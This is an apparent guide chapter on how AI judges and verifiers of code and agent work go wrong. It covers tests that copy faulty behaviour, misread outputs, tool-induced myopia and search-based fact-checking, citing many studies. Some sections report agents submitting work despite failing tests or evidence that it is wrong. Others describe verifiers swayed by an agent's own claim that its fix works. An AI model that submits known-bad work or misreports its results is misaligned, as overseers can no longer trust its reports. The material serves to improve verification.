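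Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's count because most of their hidden rules are broad, but a few are narrow. In some games, the hidden rule is that all three numbers are prime, and a model might guess that at least one must be. The triple 2, 4, 6 fits that guess but gets a "no", so a test counted as confirming the guess refutes it. Telling a judge of code to find an input on which correct code and a plausible faulty version would differ is therefore more useful than telling it to falsify. For leap-year code, the judge would then test 1900 or 2000, depending on the fault it was looking for.

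### Expected values copied from the code

Even an input that triggers a fault won't reveal it if the judge takes the expected value from the code it is testing. In one case, a Java method that checks whether two pieces of text are the same wrongly treated identical text as different when it was stored in two different types of object. A model that saw this faulty version wrote a test asserting that "abc" in one type differs from "abc" in the other.

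*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 methods containing real bugs from open-source Java projects. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote tests from each faulty method and, separately, from its corrected version. When the models saw the faulty version, 3.8% of their tests expected the buggy behavior and 3.0% revealed the bug. When they saw the corrected version, 0.5% expected the buggy behavior and 8.5% revealed the bug.

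A further 16% of the tests written from faulty code were wrong on both versions. On average, at least one endorsing test appeared for 62 of the 318 methods, while a revealing test appeared for only 45. Models with reasoning wrote more endorsing tests than those without (4.6% against 2.9%), perhaps because they are better at working out what the faulty code returns.

An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), varied whether the model also saw a description of the task. It tested eleven models, the strongest of which were versions of GPT-4, on 470 short programming tasks. The table shows the results averaged over three task collections. The last column gives the percentage of tasks for which every test had the right expected value.

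| What the model saw | Tests with the right expected value (%) | Tasks with every value right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72 | 48 |
| Description and correct code | 74 | 45 |
| Description and faulty code | 47 | 27 |
| Correct code only | 62 | 34 |
| Faulty code only | 47 | 28 |

Adding the description made almost no difference when the models could see the faulty code. Without any code, they did nearly as well as with correct code, so reading the code brought little benefit and a large risk. The last column matters if a judge accepts only code that passes every test. Given the description and correct code, such a judge would still have rejected that code in 55% of tasks. These models are old, but the tasks were also short, and results were worse on real projects. Huang and colleagues dropped most of their 993 real-world tasks because the models wrote no correct tests for them.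 On the remaining 41, models found 13.5% of bugs after seeing correct code and 7.1% after seeing faulty code.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much faulty code misled the models by counting every test that the faulty code passed. Zhao and colleagues object that most such tests are merely uninformative and don't show that the models were misled, because in their data the corrected code also passed 94% of them.

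### Discarding the test that fails

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, criticised two test generators, CoverAgent and CoverUp, whose design favours tests that the current code passes. If the code is faulty, these tools reject tests that would reveal the bug and may keep tests that treat the faulty behaviour as correct.

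*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect on 145 past changes to the Python packages SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Software inserted small faults into the changed code. The researchers kept only faults that the package's own tests missed and that a model could expose within eight tries. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the change and the faulty code after it, and the model wrote a test for the changed lines. It could revise the test until the faulty code passed, for up to six turns. The table shows percentages of the final tests.

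| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Revealing | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Uninformative | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Wrong on both | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

A generator that kept only passing tests would have discarded every test that revealed the fault. Between 11% and 29% of the tests it kept, depending on the package, would have treated the faulty behavior as correct. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error, and the model's test expected that error. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that treated faulty behavior as correct expected an error of some kind, so a test that expects a normal call to fail is suspect.

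Only 11% to 14% of the failing tests revealed the fault, and the rest would also have failed on correct code. A judge that treated every failure as proof of a bug would reject a lot of correct code, so it has to find out why a test failed before discarding the test or relying on it. The faults were artificial and only one small model wrote the tests, so the percentages may differ for real bugs and stronger models.

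Tests written by models can still catch bugs that people's tests miss. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), models given relevant context from the project wrote tests that caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while general-purpose tests written by people caught 17%.

### Writing tests before reading the code

Faulty code distorts expected values, so one remedy is to hide the code while the model writes the tests. Zhao and colleagues had a model describe in words what each faulty method was meant to do, then asked for tests in a new prompt without the method's code. In a stronger version, the model looked for likely faults before writing the description.

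| What the model saw when writing tests | Endorsing tests (%) | Revealing tests (%) | Bugs revealed, of 318 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.8 | 3.0 | 45 |
| Faulty code and description | 3.8 | 3.2 | 52 |
| Description only | 2.7 | 4.5 | 73 |
| Description written after looking for faults | 1.9 | 5.0 | 87 |
| Neither | 1.6 | 2.5 | 55 |

The description helped much more when it replaced the code than when it accompanied it. When models looked for faults while still seeing the code, they revealed bugs in only 54 methods. Even with neither code nor description, they revealed more bugs than when they were shown the faulty code. Replacing the code with the description did slightly increase the share of tests that were wrong on both versions of the code, from 16% to 18%.

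These descriptions came from the faulty code, so some repeated the bug. Zhao and colleagues checked all 318 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 48 repeated the bug and 198 described the correct behaviour. A judge often has the original task description and can write its tests from that.

A judge that writes tests from a requirement also has to keep the code from influencing them. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a written requirement and code meant to meet it. They told the agents to treat the requirement as the standard and did not say whether the code was correct. The researchers then ran the agents' tests on correct code, on code that broke the requirement, and on a correct variant that differed only in ways the requirement allowed. No agent's tests gave the right result on all of these for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Success rates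 fell by 19 to 31 percentage points when the code the agents had seen was faulty.

A judge that writes checks from the task alone may add requirements that the task doesn't contain. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a checking program for each of 222 tasks, using only what an agent would receive before starting the task. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The programs from GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, accepted 67% of valid solutions.

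In one task, a customer wanted to return three office items. The checking program recognised office items from a list of keywords that left out headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid solutions. In records from nine of the models, programs that rejected every solution to a task produced 88% to 96% of false rejections. Such programs also inflate the figures for rejecting invalid solutions, since they reject all of those too.

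The models had tested their own checking programs, but the tests would not have exposed these mistakes. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs written by GPT-6 Astra. The model had tested eight of them only with solutions that its mistaken condition allowed. One of these programs rejected legitimate changes to certain files, but every correct solution the model tried changed a different file. This is Wason's problem again, with the checking program as the guess that is too narrow. The model submitted the other eight although no correct solution had passed them.

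More reasoning did not solve this. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 of its allowed trial runs on 77 of 127 tasks, compared with 4 tasks at low effort, and its overall score barely changed. Yin and colleagues suggest saving some runs for the finished program, then changing a detail that the task leaves open and breaking a condition that it sets. They have not tested this advice, but one of their cases supports the first part. On a task to exchange an item in a shop, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange and used the result to write its check, which accepted all nine valid solutions and rejected all eight invalid ones. In another run, it never completed the exchange, and its check rejected all seventeen solutions.

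## Reading program output and error messages

After running code, a judge receives the text the program printed and an exit status, a number that is normally 0 if the program finished without trouble. If the program crashed, the text includes an error trace, which lists the calls that led to the crash. If the program ran tests, the text usually ends with a summary such as "1 failed, 5 passed". If a run takes too long, the surrounding software stops it, and the judge may get no trace or summary at all.

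A run can fail because of the submitted code, the test or the environment (the machine and its libraries, settings and network). The output often fits more than one of these causes.

### Five short outputs

Suppose an agent had to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, or `None` if the list is empty. It submitted this file, `median.py`:

```
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
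    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

The judge's first run stops before any test starts:

```
test_median.py, line 1: import numpy as np
ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'numpy'
1 error                                   exit status 2
```

The judge's sandbox (the isolated machine where it runs code) lacks NumPy, a mathematics library. The judge's own test file imported NumPy, so this output doesn't show whether the median function works. The judge should install NumPy or rewrite the test without it, then run the test again. If the agent's file had imported NumPy, the judge would need to check whether the project lists it as a required library. If it does, the sandbox is incomplete, and if it doesn't, the code may also fail for its users.

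With NumPy installed, one test fails:

```
assert median([3, 1, 4, 2]) == 2
assert 2.5 == 2
1 failed, 5 passed                        exit status 1
```

An assertion is a condition that must hold for a test to pass. The function returned 2.5 and the assertion required 2, but the output doesn't show which value is correct. The median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two, here 2 and 3, so the test is wrong. The judge could confirm this by calling Python's `statistics.median` on the same list.

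Another test crashes:

```
test_median.py, line 9: assert median([]) is None
median.py, line 6: return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
IndexError: list index out of range       exit status 1
```

The program crashed on line 6 of the agent's file, which tried to look up a value in an empty list. The task asks for `None` in this case, so the code is wrong. If the task had not mentioned empty lists, the judge would have been testing something that nobody had required. A program can also crash some distance from the mistake. *Similar Pattern Annotation via Retrieval Knowledge for LLM-Based Test Code Fault Localization* (2026) gives an example of a test that fails on line 8 because line 3 describes a rectangle as a square.

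A test on a very long list never finishes:

```
test_large_list ...
stopped after 60 seconds                  exit status 124
```

When a test of a sorting function times out, the function may be stuck or slow, the test may take a long time to build its list, or the machine may be overloaded. The judge can time the function alone on 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 numbers. If the time roughly doubles at each step, the function is scaling as a sort should, and the judge should look at the test or the time limit. If the time quadruples, the function is doing far more work than it needs to. If even a one-line program times out, the problem is the machine.

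Finally, the judge moves its tests to a new file and uses Python's built-in test runner:

```
Ran 0 tests in 0.000s
OK                                        exit status 0
```

The test runner ran no tests, because it looks for files whose names begin with `test` and the judge had named its file `check_median.py`. Python versions before 3.12 report such a run as a success. The judge should rename the file and check that the number of tests run matches the number it wrote.

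### Code, test or environment

In each of these cases, the judge can find the source of a failure by changing one thing and running again.

| What to run | If it fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line program in the same sandbox | The environment is broken | The environment can run basic code |
| The same test on code known to be correct | The test or the environment is at fault | The submitted code is the likely cause |
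| The same test and code in a fresh sandbox | The code or the test is the likely cause | The first sandbox was at fault, or the result varies between runs |

A judge seldom has code known to be correct, but when an agent has changed an existing program, the judge can use the earlier version as a reference. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) did this for model-written tests that failed after a change. It attributed the failure to the test if the test also failed on the original program, and to the change only if the test passed on the original and ran the altered lines.

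A test that passes before a code change and fails after it doesn't prove that the change is wrong. The test can fail because the engineer meant to change the behaviour it checks, which an error trace can't show. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 231 such tests among 22,126 that models had written for Meta's software. Language-model judges then read the failure message, the trace, the code change and its apparent purpose, and rated how likely each failure was to be a real bug. A separate program looked for known patterns, such as a crashed test runner or a web server that was down. The team asked engineers about 41 failures, and 8 turned out to be bugs, 4 of them serious.

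The judges were right more than 98% of the time when they dismissed a failure as a false alarm. Becker and colleagues point out that a judge that dismissed every failure would also score highly, because almost all the failures were false alarms. They consider it more important that discarding the lowest-rated failures cut human reviewers' work by about 70% and, they believe, lost no real bugs.

Some systems rely on the type of error. The judge in *EnvPilot* (2026) decides whether an agent has set up a project's environment correctly. It is instructed to accept a failed assertion, since the test at least ran, and to reject a missing library or a connection refused because of bad settings. The same distinction is a useful first guess when judging code, but it has exceptions. A misspelt library name in the submission produces the same "module not found" message as a library missing from the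 sandbox, and an assertion can fail because a server returned nothing.

Environment faults are a common cause of test failures. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) examined 435 failures of tests that models had written to reproduce reported bugs. Among the mechanical failures, environment errors were the largest group, ahead of calls to the wrong function. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a system that repaired tests for a website. Page-load timeouts appeared in 40% of its 300 reports, even after it had corrected how the tests located items on the page. Better tests could not solve the problem because the browser had not fully recovered.

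A judge that must choose between pass and fail has no good answer when the environment breaks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording an infrastructure error and trying again, without crediting or blaming the code. It also recommends counting these errors, because leaving them out can make the remaining runs unrepresentative. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise instructs a verifier to report "unverified", with the reason, if it can't run the decisive check.

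Another safeguard is to test the explanation for a failure. In *SetupX* (2026), one model lists suspected faults in a project's set-up, and another runs one or two commands of its own to confirm or refute each one. The system also separates faults that the set-up caused from those that were already in the project.

### Symptoms blamed on the wrong line

A model may still go wrong when a tool does the arithmetic, though running a program should be more reliable than predicting what it will do. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examined models that tried to work out a program's result by reading it. Giving them tools corrected 58% of the failures caused by computation errors, but the rest remained.

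In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested how running code changes a model's verdict. They collected 32 Python programs that simulate physical processes such as the spread of heat or the motion of a wave. They made a faulty version of each that still ran without crashing, for instance by reversing a plus or minus sign. The faults appeared only in the numbers the program produced, which might grow without limit or turn into "NaN" ("not a number"). Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged each program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, either changing and rerunning the program or analysing its saved results, before judging it again.

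Running the code raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points when it had no extended reasoning. Gemini 3.7 with high reasoning was already 93% accurate and gained only 1.9 points. But a correct verdict did not always come with a correct diagnosis. The output of one faulty program contained NaN values, and Gemini 2.5 correctly judged the simulation invalid. It attributed the failure to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was correct, and missed a reversed subtraction elsewhere. An agent acting on this feedback would have changed correct code without fixing the error.

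When Gemini 2.5 correctly rejected code, 31% of its explanations identified none of the real faults and 21% made a false claim about the code, even with reasoning on. Gemini 3.7 always identified at least one faulty line and made false claims in 3% to 5% of cases. Another language model assessed these explanations. A human expert checked 20 of them and disagreed with that model about false claims in two, both from Gemini 2.5. The expert was more lenient both times, so the 21% may be somewhat too high.

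Berman and colleagues also replaced the comments in each program with comments from a program for a different kind of equation. Comments don't affect what a program does. After running the programs with misleading comments, Gemini 2.5 without reasoning passed only 25% of the valid ones and reversed some of its correct rejections. The comments may not explain all of its false rejections, because models also tended to fault simple but acceptable choices in the original programs. Gemini 3.7 was much less affected and never abandoned a correct verdict after running the code.

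Another way to compare the two models is to count how often each gave a faulty program a higher score than its valid twin. This measure doesn't depend on how strict a model is. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 made this error 12% of the time before running the code and 13% after. With reasoning, the rate fell from 15% to 6%. By this measure, running the code helped Gemini 2.5 only when reasoning was on, although its accuracy also rose with reasoning off.

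Models may also distrust correct output. In a separate experiment, Berman and colleagues gave eight open-weight models a program, its equations, a description in words and a table of numerical results, and asked which of the four was inconsistent with the rest. The models wrongly blamed the numbers in 21% of cases when the program was at fault, 15% when the description was, and 8% when the equations were. They blamed any other correct item in at most 9% of cases. The models could not run anything, so they could not check where the numbers came from.

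A judge that edits code can create its own misleading evidence. In early trials, a model introduced a fault while rewriting a program and then reported it as a fault in the original. Berman and colleagues responded by showing the model the original program and its first verdict again before accepting a final answer. They did not measure how much this helped. A judge could also keep an untouched copy of the program and check whether any failure also occurs there before giving a verdict.

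### Passing runs taken as proof

Gemini 3.7 made a different mistake when judging a wave simulation with an extra force that broke conservation laws. It compared the saved results with expected values, found that they matched closely, and passed the program. But it had checked for behaviour that the faulty program produced, so the match was not evidence that the physics was right.

Mathematics has simple examples of this error. Suppose an agent claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A judge that tests n = 0 to 39 gets 40 primes, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The program's output is correct, but 40 cases can't prove a claim about all whole numbers.

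In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) call this kind of error "tool-induced myopia", in which a model substitutes the result of a computation for the reasoning the problem requires. They gave seven models 1,000 competition problems for which Python was useful but not enough, and compared each model's solutions with and without a code interpreter. These models were solving problems rather than grading them. The table shows averages, and its last two rows cover only solutions with correct final answers.

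| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers (%) | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Steps of the reference solution missing (%) | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Solutions preferred for their reasoning (%) | 52.4 | 47.6 |

Using code raised the models' average accuracy by 5.5 points, and o4-mini's by 19.3, but made their reasoning slightly worse on average. They made fewer arithmetic errors but more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions. The decline in reasoning did not hold for every model. GPT-5, which graded the reasoning, preferred the solutions with code in 58.6% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4 and 50.9% for o4-mini. A solution can also be valid without following the reference, so a missing step is not always a gap in the reasoning.

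For most models, the disadvantage grew with the number of tool calls. Harder problems may need more calls, so the calls themselves may not be the cause. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as suspicious, and found that 54% used computation in place of reasoning. This figure doesn't show how common the error is overall, because they only read solutions marked as suspicious.

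They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was to instruct the model to treat code results "only as helpful hints" and derive the answer mathematically. The resulting solutions won 52.7% of the grader's comparisons with the original ones, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was to train the model on pairs of solutions with the same answer, one well argued and one that relied on code. The trained model's solutions won 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%. A separate model that checks individual steps gave lower scores after both remedies, so neither improved every aspect of the reasoning.

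Individual steps can also succeed while the whole task fails. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an agent that had to add a session to an event. After a tool error, it created a duplicate event and added the session to the wrong one. Each later call reported success, so a judge reading only the agent's record might have passed the work. Comparing the database before and after showed that the intended event had not changed. In another case, the agent's record showed that it had succeeded, but the database looked unchanged, so a strict checking program would have failed it. The system gives its judge both the record and the results of the database checks to avoid passing failed work or failing successful work.

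### Running tests or reading the agent's record

Two kinds of verifier are common in software engineering. Execution-based verifiers run tests, while execution-free verifiers read the proposed fix and often the agent's record of how it made the fix. *R2E-Gym* compared them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. An agent produced 26 candidate fixes for each problem, and each verifier chose one.

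The execution-based verifier first kept the candidates that did best on the project's existing tests. It then wrote new tests and chose the candidate that passed the most, which was correct for 43.7% of problems. The execution-free verifier, a model trained to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a fix was correct, chose a correct one for 42.8%. The two verifiers had different weaknesses. Tests could not separate two fixes that passed the same number of them, and a few tests favoured wrong fixes, as in the previous section. The execution-free verifier could give any two fixes different scores, but its scores could depend on how the agent described its work.

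In one case, the verifier approved a wrong fix after the agent had written "Great! The fix works". The researchers found that this passage was among the two parts of the record that received the most attention (the model's internal weights on its input), though attention is only a rough guide to why a model gave an answer. When they trained a verifier on fixes without the record, the success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They interpret this as reliance on the agent's account, but the record also contains real test results, so some of the drop may come from losing useful evidence.

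Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. The combined verifier discarded fixes that the reading model ranked low, chose among the rest by test results, and used the reading model's score to break ties. It picked a correct fix for 51% of problems. For 64.4% of problems, at least one of the 26 candidates was correct, so the verifier failed on about one in five of the problems it could have gotten right. With only the project's existing tests, it reached 47.4%, which suggests that the new tests helped despite their faults.

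Choosing the best of 26 fixes is easier in one respect than deciding whether a single fix is correct, because a verifier can rank fixes well even if it scores all of them too high. *SWE-RM* (2025) therefore argues that developers should measure not only how well a verifier ranks fixes but also its accuracy and its calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

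A stricter design requires the verifier to supply evidence that someone else can run. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a verifier with a sandbox must report whether a submitted program is correct, gives a wrong answer, crashes, fails to compile, or uses too much time or memory. It must also explain any failure and write a short program that generates an input to trigger it. Separate software then runs the submitted program on that input. A valid input that makes the program fail proves a fault even if the official tests missed it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is correct.

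### Long logs and missing lines

The five outputs above are only a few lines long, but real ones can be far longer. In *LogDx-CI*, Oin (2026) collected logs from 35 failed runs of automated build-and-test systems. The median log had about 5,000 lines and the longest about 200,000, so a model often receives only an extract.

The lines a judge needs may be anywhere in a program's output. A Python traceback ends with the error type, so a log that keeps only the beginning can lose it. When a program fails to compile, the first error may have caused all the others, and a log that keeps only the end can lose that first error. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose software replaces longer outputs with a summary, such as a note that a command ran and printed 312 lines. If the command ran tests, a judge that saw only that note could not tell whether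 they had passed.

Shortened tool outputs may be rare overall and still affect most runs. *TurnCost* (2026) found signs of shortened text in 518 of 56,164 tool outputs (0.9%), spread across 367 of 600 runs. It recommends that software indicate when it has removed text and give the model a way to retrieve it.

Oin's results support the second part of this advice. He compared 11 ways of shortening logs, such as keeping the last 200 lines. When models had to diagnose the failure from the shortened log alone, the best and worst methods differed by 0.42 on his diagnosis score. When the models could make further calls, the difference shrank to 0.059, but models given poor extracts needed two to four times as many calls to make up for them. One of the best methods had a small model summarise the log first.

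A judge may need only a short, precise report. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents that trace faults in data systems to their cause. On ten cases, the researchers removed the build-and-test log but kept an exact description of the failing test. GPT-5's score for finding the cause barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.42, and its rate of successful repairs went from 0.58 to 0.62. In another test, they also replaced the description with a generic one, and the agents became much worse at finding the cause. Ten cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that a report should at least name the failing test and give the expected and actual values.

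Some checks need the full log and more time. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a Claude Opus 5 judge grades research projects by AI agents. The judge has a small program for extracting parts of logs that run to several megabytes. It normally has 90 minutes, but gets three and a half hours for projects that take longer to rerun. The extra time should prevent some timeouts from looking like failures.

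### Known failures submitted anyway

A model can also read an output correctly and then ignore it, though the evidence for this comes from agents doing tasks, not from judges. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed essential information from database and software tasks and let agents ask a simulated person for it. A language model then sorted the agents' failures by type, one of which was submitting work despite explicit evidence that it was wrong.

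In the database tasks, ignoring bad results accounted for 8 of Claude Opus 4.6's 20 "alignment" failures, a category for agents that pursue the wrong goal or make up information. It accounted for 29% to 35% of such failures in the other three models. When agents had no way to ask for help, Claude's count was 9 of 20. In a typical case, Claude reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. In the software tasks, agents submitted code after seeing tests fail, and GPT-5.3 Codex resubmitted several times even after a prompt to reconsider. These shares describe a small group of failures, so they don't show how often agents ignore bad results overall. Agents must also submit something to finish, whereas a judge that sees a failed test can report it.

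For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of three models working with files, tables and databases. He identified four patterns of failure, one of which included uneven recovery from errors. One task was to create files in a folder that did not exist. An agent that tried would get an error message, which was enough to show that it should create the folder first. Size did not guarantee reliability. On some tasks, Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's better results mainly to reinforcement learning after its initial training, because an earlier model with the same architecture scored lower.

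*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes that a model may flag suspicious work but may not overrule the result of running the tests. This rule would stop a judge from excusing a failed run, such as the crash on an empty list. It would also stop the judge from accepting the median function that failed because a test wrongly required 2 instead of 2.5, so someone would have to check the tests before making their results binding.

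## Accepting a tool result that is wrong

A tool can run without an error and still return a false result. A judge that accepts every result will repeat these mistakes in its verdicts, but it gains nothing from its tools if it rejects them all. How much a result should change the judge's assessment depends on how often the tool returns that result for correct work compared with incorrect work.

### How far to trust a fallible check

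Suppose 20% of an agent's answers are wrong, and the judge has a check that flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, the check flags 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones, so 18 of the 26 flagged answers (69%) are wrong. If the check instead flags 30% of right answers, it flags 24 right ones along with the same 18 wrong ones, so only 18 of the 42 flagged answers (43%) are wrong.

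Bayes' rule, used earlier for passed tests, gives the same figures:

```
odds that the answer is wrong, after a flag
  = odds before × P(flag if wrong) / P(flag if right)

10% false alarms:   1/4 × 0.9/0.1 = 9/4, or 69%
30% false alarms:   1/4 × 0.9/0.3 = 3/4, or 43%
```

| Out of 100 answers, 20 of them wrong | 10% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 18 | 18 |
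| Right answers flagged | 8 | 24 |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 69% | 43% |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Errors if the judge always obeys the check | 10 | 26 |

With 30% false alarms, a judge that always follows the check is wrong in 24 of its 42 rejections and makes 26 errors in all. A judge that ignored the check and passed every answer would make 20. The check is still useful, because an answer it doesn't flag is very likely right. The judge should look again at any answer the check flags. If it can't, rejecting the answer makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.33 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (24 divided by 18).

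A judge could run a second check of the same quality on the 42 flagged answers and reject only those flagged twice. If the two checks make mistakes independently, about 16 wrong answers and 7 right ones get a second flag, so 69% of the rejections are correct. Total errors fall from 26 to 11. This requires 42 extra checks for every 100 answers and lets about two more wrong answers through. But if both checks rely on the same outdated page, the second flag adds no information. The same problem arises when a judge consults the page that misled the agent.

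A flag is also less reliable when fewer answers are wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong instead of 20%, an answer flagged by the check with 10% false alarms has a 32% chance of being wrong, down from 69%. The 20% in the example is realistic for some work. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators examine 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Of the 1,179 claims that the annotators could confirm or refute, 21% were wrong. The annotators could neither confirm nor refute another 559 from the sources.

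A check's false alarm rate is harder to establish, because the labels used to measure it may be wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) presents a fact-checker whose verdicts differed from the labels in an existing collection on 90 of 200 claims. Experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without knowing which verdict came from the fact-checker, and agreed with the fact-checker's verdict on 28. The experts could use search engines and language models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the fact-checker.

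### SAFE and the limits of search snippets

Wei, Yang and colleagues built SAFE, the search-based fact-checker, in 2024. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes the tool's steps, as does *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reused SAFE in a study of how people can oversee AI.

1. A language model splits a long answer into single facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that vague references, such as "he" or "the film", become names that a search engine can use.
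3. It decides whether each fact is worth checking and sets the irrelevant ones aside.
4. It writes Google queries for each remaining fact.
5. It reasons about the search results and rates the fact as supported or unsupported.

Errors can enter before any search, and even a perfect search can't correct them. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE extracted and found 12.68% of them incomplete, often because the rewriting in step 2 dropped necessary context. The splitting in step 1 also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer. *VERISCORE* adds that SAFE's developers measured its accuracy only on biographies, although they applied it to 38 topics. It also reports that SAFE did worse on subjects that focus less on named people and things.

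Other errors come from the search results. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE uses only snippets, the few lines of each page that a search engine displays. It rated the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays as unsupported because no snippet stated it outright, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. Many "unsupported" ratings are false alarms like this one, since short snippets can omit true facts.

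SAFE also made the opposite mistake, accepting the claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. It sent Google five queries about the claim, but the results were misleading, and so repetitive that they provided little more evidence than a single search. A rival fact-checker that sent one query and worked through the top five results judged both claims correctly, though its developers chose these examples to show its advantage.

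Newer judges keep most of this procedure but may read more. The judge in *DailyReport* (2026), a collection of everyday research tasks, extracts claims and writes queries for them. It can then fetch whole pages, including those the report cites.

### Outdated and unreliable pages

A judge that can open pages may still decide from snippets. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. In one type of test, they asked the model whether a claim was accurate, much as a judge would check an agent's report. On 8 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check the claim that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

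Searching helped every model overall, with accuracy on such claims between 46% and 58% without search and between 77% and 98% with it. But across all types of question, models that opened no page gave an outdated answer 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for those that opened and cited one. Snippets alone were often ambiguous in sports, where the old club appeared for 70% of the players and the new club for 72%.

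The questions on which models open pages may be easier than the others, so Walters and colleagues also put the right Wikipedia page directly in the prompt. The table shows how many of about 50 outdated sports claims each model accepted.

| Model | No evidence | Had to search | Page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
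| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Supplying the page nearly eliminated the error in the two larger models. Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures. Qwen accepted more outdated claims with evidence than without it, perhaps because it seldom answered "accurate" when it had none. It still made eight errors after reading the right page.

Comparing an answer with the page it cites would catch many of these mistakes. When models answered questions and cited sources, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers, but in only 6 of 694 for current ones. Outdated answers made up only about 5% of the total, but a contradicted answer still had an 82% chance of being outdated because false alarms were so rare. However, people identified or confirmed every contradiction, and an automatic check would probably raise more false alarms.

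Pages can mislead in ways other than being old. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models 144 questions, along with pages containing the answer and a growing variety of misleading pages. Some were outdated, and others answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. The researchers also put new dates on old pages and changed names in accurate ones to make them false. These doctored pages had suspicious invented web addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info", but a final test hid all addresses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Filtered" means that a model first judged each page's relevance and reliability and removed the poor ones.

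| Misleading pages added | GPT-5.4 mini | Filtered | GLM-4.7-Flash | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | – | 64.2 | – |
| Outdated | 64.6 | 62.5 | 56.8 | 61.1 |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6 | 52.8 | 51.4 | 55.9 |
| Doctored pages too, addresses shown | 43.1 | 57.6 | 34.8 | 19.8 |
| Doctored pages too, addresses hidden | 34.0 | 43.1 | 28.6 | 18.9 |

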